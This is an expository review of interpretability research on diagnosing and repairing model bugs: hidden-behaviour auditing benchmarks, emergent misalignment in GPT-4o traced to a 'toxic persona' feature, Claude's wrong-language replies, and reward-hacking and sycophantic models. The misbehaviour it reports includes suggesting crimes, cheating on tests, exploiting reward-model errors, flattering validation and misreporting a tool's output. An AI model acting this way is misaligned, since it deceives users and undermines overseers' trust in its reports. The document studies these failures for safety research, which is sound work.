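Circuit tracing may have failed for the more practical reason that its output was too long. The team had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.1 may have had trouble finding the useful parts.

Gradients were better at showing which facts mattered than at revealing the full rule. For models that gave no explanation, RelP raised GPT-5.1's accuracy in naming the relevant facts from 61.6 to 78.4 on a 100-point scale. But a rule such as "buy if the price is below $40,000" also needs the right threshold, which gradient scores don't show. For rules that depended on four facts, the predictions were between 56% and 61% correct with every tool.

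A simple program did almost as well as RelP without using a language model or anything from inside the network. It generated 200,000 possible rules, kept those that fitted the ten decisions and let them vote on each new car. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on models with false explanations. The program had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took, but GPT-5.1 had clearly not got everything it could out of the ten decisions. Some of the benefit from gradients may have come from helping GPT-5.1 use those decisions better.

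The team also had an AI coding agent try to improve on RelP. Over about 25 hours, it tested 78 variations, including many that used SAE features or attention weights. It gained only one or two percentage points and found no new source of useful information.

### The most a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool could improve the best possible predictions. Let *D* be the ten known decisions, *V* the model's stated explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new car and *Y* the model's decision about it. If *A* is the accuracy of a perfect reasoner with the information in brackets, then

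0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The term *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. Its unit is the nat, and a yes-or-no decision contains at most 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.01 nats can raise accuracy by at most √(0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.07, or about seven percentage points.

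The left side of the formula is zero because a perfect reasoner can always ignore the tool. For the right side, suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 50% chance that the model will buy a certain car. The tool changes this to 60% in half of such cases and to 40% in the other half. If the reasoner always chooses the likelier answer, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. In general, accuracy can't rise by more than the average change in the estimated probability. By Pinsker's inequality, a change of a given size requires a minimum amount of information. In this example the tool supplies 0.0201 nats, which limits the gain to 10.03 percentage points, just above the actual gain of ten.

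If the model's own explanation already gives the full rule, the tool has no new information to add and the limit is zero. A test of an internal tool therefore needs a strong comparison that uses only prompts. But the limit applies to a perfect reasoner. A real agent can gain more if a tool draws its attention to something it had missed, or less if the agent overlooks useful clues, as the agents in AuditBench did.

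### A diagnosis and an accidental repair

AuditBench and Pando both score how well AI agents diagnose models. An agent succeeds on AuditBench if any of its ten guesses describes the hidden behaviour, and on Pando if its rule predicts the model's decisions. Neither benchmark requires the agent to remove the behaviour, though the one by Rachum and colleagues would. An engineer who knows that a model opposes AI regulation still doesn't know which training documents caused this, or what else retraining would change.

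While checking their models, however, Sheshadri and colleagues found and repaired a bug they had not planted. They had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of investigations and look for odd behaviour besides the planted kind. Some models did not stop at the end of an answer and went on to write the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts the team checked, almost all of them from models trained with KTO.

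That pointed to the KTO training data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs gave the model a user's message to imitate instead of an assistant's answer. The team corrected the data and retrained the affected models. In the worst case, the share of test answers with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms.

They then checked three of the retrained models for other damage. These models kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on tests of following instructions, but they sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts, such as the number of weights in PRISM-4. The team regards this as a normal side effect of this kind of training. The diagnosis had come from reading transcripts and inspecting the training data, without any tools that look inside a model.

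## Internal features behind misaligned versions of GPT-4o

In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked inside a model to explain a strange bug. In one example, someone who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. GPT-4o suggests freelancing, selling valuables and short-term consulting. A copy that OpenAI fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

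This is emergent misalignment, which Rosser and Lee also produced with risky financial advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) caused it in GPT-4o by training the model on eight kinds of incorrect advice and on insecure code. Training on correct answers about the same topics did not cause it. They measured it by giving each model 44 open-ended prompts and having a grading model judge how many answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

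The team had added the bad advice itself, so it knew which data caused the problem. The puzzle was why wrong information about cars would change an answer about money.

### A feature for villains

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.

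A feature can be more active without causing misalignment, so the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features and checked whether its answers became misaligned. For the 40 most promising features, they then looked for the greatest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

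The strongest of the ten features was one the team called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it activated on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

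This suggests that fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens one of the many kinds of character that GPT-4o learned to imitate from its original training text. The kind of character who gives bad car advice also gives bad advice about money. A further test supports this explanation. When the team steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, its loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Training on bad advice therefore favours activating the toxic persona feature.

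Wang and colleagues show the sizes of the steering effects only in charts. According to OpenAI, subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also made some answers become incoherent or end abruptly, and OpenAI compares the method to a "blunt instrument".

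Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a replication on four smaller open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical, legal and security advice, which made 17% to 35% of its answers misaligned. They then steered well-behaved versions of the models. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. In the other three models, the strongest feature made 16% to 35% of answers misaligned.

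From the features whose activation had changed most, Vetter and colleagues picked 126 whose descriptions sounded relevant, but only 25 of them caused misalignment. Features picked at random from the same pool almost never did, so reading the descriptions helped. How much a feature's activation had changed did not predict how well it would steer the model.

### 120 correct examples

Wang and colleagues tested further training in more detail than any other repair. They took the model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned.

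This repair did not need the feature. An engineer who knows that a model went wrong after training on bad examples would probably try good ones anyway, and fine-tuning on 120 examples takes far fewer resources than training an SAE with 2.1 million features. The feature does help explain why health advice can repair a model damaged by insecure code. If training has given the model the wrong character, examples of the right one may help whatever their topic.

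The feature also gave some indication of how complete the repair was. The toxic persona became less active during training on health advice but did not return to its original level. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Testing its code directly would have shown that too, but the feature might be useful where nobody has thought of the right test.

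Wang and colleagues see more promise in early warnings. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other tests.

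A natural alternative is to have a language model read the training examples, which worked perfectly on Rosser and Lee's mixture of good and bad financial advice, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison with this method. They also began with prompts known to reveal the problem. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Someone who read all 100 descriptions could have found these features, but would still have had to work out how they affected the model's behaviour.

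If the villain comes from the original training text, an engineer might want to remove that text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated 23 of the harmful features. Many were about villains, domination and abuse. But fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, even after a language model had cleaned them up and added matching questions. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers, written by a language model on the same themes, made up to 10.4% of answers misaligned. Similar material based on random pages reached 4.0% in the same model. Pages that activate a feature may not have caused the bug, and the researchers did not test this by removing the pages and training a model from the start.

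### Which features caused this answer?

Ranking features by how much their activation changed requires a healthy model for comparison and may miss the features that matter. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a method that needs only the faulty model. They take prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, pair a good answer with a bad one to the same prompt, and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer.

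The direct way would be to reset one feature to its average level, see how much less likely the answer becomes, and repeat this for every feature. With around two million features, that would take too long. They use gradients to approximate the result:

contribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the model's activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* is its average activation over many other prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The second bracket measures how much stronger the feature is than usual. The gradient *g* measures how the loss on the answer responds to a small change in the activation, and *g* · *d* is the part of *g* in the feature's direction. If strengthening the feature would make the answer more likely, *g* · *d* is negative, and the minus sign makes the contribution positive.

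Suppose a feature for outrage is 2 units stronger than usual. Its *g* · *d* is −0.4 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, so its contributions are 0.8 and −0.2, a difference of 1.0. A feature for medical vocabulary is 8 units stronger than usual, but its *g* · *d* is −0.05 for both answers, so it contributes 0.4 to each and the difference is zero. A ranking by activation might put medical vocabulary first, since a model trained on health advice would use more of it, but a ranking by the difference between the answers puts outrage above it.

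Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the contributions over all the tokens in a prompt, took the difference between the bad and good answers in each pair, and averaged that difference over all the pairs. They tried this on two faulty models. Thirty-five pairs came from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned. Another 148 came from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

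For each model, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the 100 features that had the largest differences in contribution and the 100 whose activation differed most from that of a healthy model. More of the features chosen by contribution than by activation could make the faulty model better or the healthy one worse, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that this is partly because the method selects features for their estimated effect on the answers, and steering measures such an effect. But choosing by contribution helps an engineer decide which of two million features to investigate.

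The same feature came first for both models. It was labelled "provocative" because it was associated with words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable" and was most active on heated political writing. Adding it to a healthy model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40% (presumably percentage points), more than any other feature tested.

Surprisingly, threats and flattery share a cause, which an engineer working on either bug might not have looked for. However, the 53% and 40% measure how much harm the feature can do to a healthy model, not how much of the original bug would disappear without it. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment were often not the best at removing it. Suppressing this feature might also affect a model's ability to write about politics, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report testing.

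### Repairs that do use features

The most successful steering repair strengthened a good feature instead of weakening a bad one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that became less active after the fine-tuning that made the models misaligned. The feature whose activity fell most was normally active at the start of the assistant's answers and on web pages with practical explanations. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and less than 1% of their answers were incoherent. The other features that reduced misalignment all made the models less coherent.

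Vetter and colleagues had similar results with features that had become weaker. These are the shares of misaligned answers from models trained on bad medical advice:

| Model | Feature strengthened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

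Models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair. The test also had only eight questions, though each model answered every question 30 times.

On their main measures, these repairs did about as well as 120 good examples. But the steering has to stay on whenever the model runs, and coherence is a narrow test of side effects. OpenAI notes that its feature makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while turning it down makes them whimsical, so keeping it turned up might make the model's fiction dull.

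An engineer can also use features to remove a spurious signal. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a method called SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could do equally well by learning either profession or gender. Methods that give more weight to unusual examples cannot help, because the data contains no female professors or male nurses.

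SHIFT again uses gradients to estimate which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy, and it found 67. The researchers looked at the text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language. They set these 55 to zero, and in one version also retrained the classifier on the same biased data. The table shows results on a balanced set of biographies, in percent. The second column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, and should be close to 50.

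| Method | Correct profession | Match with gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Classifier limited to named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
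| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, making it one of the clearest cases of an internal explanation leading to a repair. People's choices also worked better for the worst-performing group than an automatic choice that used the balanced data. Retraining helped here, although it could have brought the gender signal back, as it did with backgrounds when users deleted concepts from image models.

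The comparisons leave out an easier repair. Someone who suspected that gender was the problem could delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies and retrain. The researchers knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features, although the method doesn't require this. The model had only 70 million weights. SHIFT can also remove only what the SAE has captured.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, applies a similar idea earlier, by removing unwanted directions from the activations during fine-tuning so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. An engineer could use it to fine-tune a model on the original data without strengthening the villain persona, but would have to find the unwanted directions first. Vetter and colleagues list it among the proposed defences against emergent misalignment, alongside two that don't require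 any features, but do not compare the three. One of the other two mixes safety examples into the training data. The other, inoculation prompting, asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked.

### Prompts, probes and plain averages

When researchers did run such comparisons, SAE features often lost. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making two Gemma models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent, and a low rating on any of them made the overall score low. The benchmark also tested how well the methods detected a concept in a text, where guessing would score 0.5.

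| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Asking the model for the concept worked best. Among methods that change activations, the difference between average activations with and without the concept gave a better direction than the SAE. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be poor for steering.

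AxBench measures how well a method adds a topic, not how well it removes a bug. For a misaligned model, the equivalent of its winning baseline would be an instruction to behave well, but the steering studies mainly compared features with other features. There is also evidence that reducing emergent misalignment doesn't require an SAE. Wang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others, who found a direction from the difference in average activations between aligned and misaligned answers. Removing it made many misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs still helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they don't quantify the speedup.

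At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, did better. The team reduced its basic research on SAEs because of this and related work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) covers tasks closer to debugging. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding spurious signals and poor data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. By December 2025, Nanda was arguing in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the DeepMind team should judge its methods by their results on concrete tasks linked to safety. He gave an example in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

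These results are evidence against SAEs more than against using a model's internals, since probes and average activations use them too. The results also depend on how well people choose and label the features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels often described individual words and missed broader ideas.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal, showed how much this mattered. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the sites, these features then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Random features with their old labels still did badly.

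Prompting remained ahead, and its scores also rose with the new labels, perhaps because the topics were simpler. The LoRA scores came from the original, possibly harder concepts, so the comparison may unfairly favour the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen see SAEs mainly as a research tool. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in production.

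## Claude's replies in the wrong language and the training data behind them

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language, and outside customers testing the model occasionally saw this too. The OpenAI researchers had deliberately trained GPT-4o on bad advice, but nobody had planted this bug, so Anthropic's researchers had to work backwards from it to find the cause.

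Anthropic published the investigation in two parts. The *System Card* (2026), released with the model in February, describes what researchers saw in the model's activations. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the tool they had used and reported a likely cause in the training data.

### Vodka and champagne

One message began, "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". The writer added that it was 3 a.m. and they felt like dying. An early version of Claude replied in Russian.

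Signs of Russian appeared in the model's activations before the message mentioned vodka, which would be the obvious cause of the wrong-language reply. The researchers found them with a tool that turns an activation into a short text, which they applied to each word of the message. At "next", the sixth word, the tool produced "the text opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia also became active. At "sitting", the tool described a message "in broken English, likely translated from Russian".

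The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and Claude still answered in Russian. They changed only one word in one message, but the test showed that Claude could make the same mistake without the word "vodka".

They also examined five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the tool's texts mentioned the language long before Claude wrote in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool was not just prone to bringing up languages. But Claude switched languages in all five conversations, so they don't show whether the same signs also appear when it replies in English.

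Claude seemed to be guessing the user's "real" native language from faint and misleading clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some of the fine-tuning data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Training on such pairs would reward a model for inferring a prompt's original language and replying in it. The team later found training data that matched this description.

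### Did Anthropic fix it?

Anthropic has not published a before-and-after measurement. The system card does not mention the training data as a cause. Neither the system card nor the paper reports how often Claude switched languages, how many faulty pairs there were, or whether correcting them and retraining the model solved the problem.

The system card reports the bug in "earlier versions", which suggests it was gone or rare by release. But bugs can fade even when nobody fixes them directly. Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes referred to instructions from a fictional company that featured in Anthropic's research, and Anthropic reports that this became much rarer without any targeted fix.

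In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says the faulty data caused the bug. The paper more cautiously presents the data as support for the team's hypothesis. That support is fairly strong because the researchers predicted an unusual kind of error before they found it. Still, a large enough dataset probably contains a few examples of almost any error, so it would help to know how many this one contained.

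### From activation to text and back

The system card called the tool an activation oracle. Unlike the activation oracles in AuditBench, which answer questions, the tool only described the activations it received. The May paper calls this kind of tool a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If its attempt is *ĥ*, training tries to minimise

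reconstruction error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The expression ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² means the squared differences between the numbers in the two activations, added up. To make the error easier to interpret, researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7 of the variance. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

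The reconstructor learns from the correct activations, as in ordinary supervised training. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives higher rewards for those that lead to better reconstructions.

This process doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. When the team started with unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages the activations came from, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries, and the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

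Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description. In one test, Claude was completing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The paper does not report a similar test for the language bug, such as changing "Russian" to "English" to see whether Claude would reply in English.

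### False details and true themes

The description "the text opens with Russian" was wrong, because the message opened in English. NLAs often produce false statements like this, which researchers call confabulation. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

The errors are mostly in the details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA. The passage supported 64% of claims about its theme, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

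Training may not remove false claims, because a description can identify an activation without describing it truthfully, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor by indicating that the passage is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the passage harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones.

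Zhang and Turner tested how false an NLA's explanations can be while still allowing accurate reconstruction. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one from ordinary summaries by Claude and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. A language model then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were plausible.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
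|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one wrote almost nothing plausible. One possible reason is that even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and the reconstructor may need little beyond those words.

Inaccurate descriptions can still be informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source passage. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the passage's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

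When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, confabulation and poor writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues limited the increase by rewarding descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations rather than for leading to one good guess.

The language investigation could succeed despite many false details because it depended on a single theme that recurred throughout each conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several words are more likely to be true. The team could also check its conclusion against the training data.

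Claims about a model's intentions are harder to check, and a mistaken one could lead to the wrong repair. In another test, Anthropic rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, but Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Just after that answer, the NLA's descriptions mentioned deception. But an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output, showed that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that more than on the tool. An engineer who trusted the descriptions alone might have tried to train Claude not to lie, when the problem was that it gave too little weight to the tool's result.

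### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test, using the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game that had learned to exploit errors in reward models. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model. In different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of them. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

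The team trained the NLA and SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents about reward models. But the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned from those documents.

According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for studying the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the common cause.

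Two of the team's choices may have helped the NLA. They applied it to a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an engineer with a new bug would not know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the comparison with prompting less neutral.

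The NLA's advantage also depended on which data the agent could search. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they did well by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the NLA didn't help. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning data did worse because they mostly looked there, and the NLA did help them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of NLA training for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Once trained, the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens. The team considers this impractical for much longer conversations.

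There is less evidence that NLAs help with bugs that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary models and tested which changes to the prompt made it stop. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a random-number function and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

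An AI agent then had to predict whether a change would affect a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with NLAs, activation oracles or SAE features than with the conversation alone. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two were lead authors on the NLA paper. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes in the prompt, and the language team looked for one in the training data, so the two results are compatible. But the champagne test was the same kind of experiment, and an AI agent can run a full set for about $1 to $2. More such tests might have shown which features of the English made Claude switch languages.

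### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI traced an odd habit in its models without reporting any use of their activations. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in harmless metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff looked for the cause after the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4.

They first checked where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

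The instructions for this personality called for playful language but not for goblins, so the staff looked for the cause in training. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers with those words.

The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality's instructions. OpenAI thinks that answers mentioning goblins earned high rewards and then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

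OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality and the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Removing the personality made goblins less common in GPT-5.4 because it removed the setting in which they appeared most, but it did not change what the model had learned. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. It published more measurements than Anthropic, but none of a model trained from the start without the faulty reward and data.

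### Could a search have found Claude's bug?

Engineers could probably have found Claude's faulty data without an NLA. When a model answers English prompts in Russian, an engineer can search the training data for English prompts with Russian answers. Language-identification software could list them with little compute. Many would be legitimate, such as requests for translations, but a language model could read the list and discard those. The engineer would not need to guess beforehand that the prompts were translations. The AuditBench team also found its malformed training pairs by inspecting the data.

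This is easier to see in hindsight. If the switching had had another cause, such as a reward that ignored the language of the answer, a search of the fine-tuning examples would have found nothing. A good idea of where to look can matter a lot, as it did for the agents that searched the wrong part of the training data in the auditing test. Influence functions might have helped narrow the search, but they could also have ranked faultless Russian conversations highly.

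Reading training records without a particular bug in mind may not have been enough to find this one. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training and flag surprising or concerning behaviour. The system card does not list language switching among the findings. But the review covered the model's own behaviour during training, so it may never have included the faulty pairs. A fairer test would be to give an engineer the fine-tuning data and a few of the Russian replies, without the NLA, and measure how long it takes to find the faulty pairs.

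## Faithfulness and usefulness for repair compared across the cases

The search for the cause of Claude's Russian replies produced a likely diagnosis but no published repair. The table compares this case with 14 others. A natural bug is one that nobody planted.

| Case | Explanation | Who used it | Bug | Compared with | What it helped with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | LIME heat maps | 27 graduate students | Planted | The same students beforehand | Noticing and diagnosing, perhaps |
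| Dog breeds (2022) | Heat maps, concept scores or influential examples | 200 people | Planted | Predictions only | Noticing, with concept scores and a warning |
| Buses and trains | Real and oracle heat maps | 43 people | Planted | No explanation | Diagnosing, perhaps, with oracle maps |
| Birds and cacti | Heat maps and concepts | 18 practitioners | Planted | Nothing | Diagnosing, probably |
| Incomes (2020) | Plots of feature effects | 11 data scientists | Planted | Nothing | Little |
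| Hockey and baseball emails | Word probabilities | 77 people, mostly non-programmers | Too few labels, by design | Labelling only | Repair, but labelling alone could do better |
| Text classifiers (FIND) | Word clouds | Crowd workers | Natural | The model beforehand | Repair in two of three tests |
| Waterbirds and MetaShift | Concepts | Six students | Planted | Reweighting without explanations | Repair, by a small margin |
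| Robots and books | Influence functions | Researchers | Planted | Simpler ways to choose data | Repair |
| Harmful answers from OLMo 2 | Training pairs ranked by activations | Researchers | Natural | Influence functions, a language model's ratings | Diagnosis and repair |
| Facts in GPT-J | Causal tracing | Researchers | True facts to overwrite | A fixed layer | Almost nothing |
| AuditBench | Tools that read a model's internals | An AI agent | Planted | Chat and prompting tools | Diagnosis, mainly in the easiest models |
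| Misaligned GPT-4o | SAE features | Researchers | Planted data, unexpected effect | No direct comparison | Diagnosis and repair |
| Professors and nurses | SAE features | Researchers | Planted | Automatic choice of features | Repair |
| Claude's Russian replies | Descriptions of activations | Researchers | Natural | Nothing | Diagnosis, probably |

Only the email study gave explanations to some people but not others and compared the models the two groups produced. Its participants were not engineers. Explanations that led to repairs usually identified something people could remove or change, such as a feature or a set of training examples. Whether an explanation did this is a better guide to whether it helped than how accurate it was.

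### Accurate explanations that did not help

The age plot in the income study showed exactly what the model did, but most of the data scientists missed the problem with the spike at 38. The word probabilities in the email program were also exact, yet people who only labelled messages got a better classifier when it could use every word.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that faithfulness is usually necessary for an explanation to be useful, but rarely enough. A heat map may correctly highlight a lesion that a radiologist has already found in a mammogram, without helping her diagnose it or decide what to do. A rejected applicant might learn that the model would have accepted someone younger, which is true but doesn't help them.

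### Inaccurate explanations that helped

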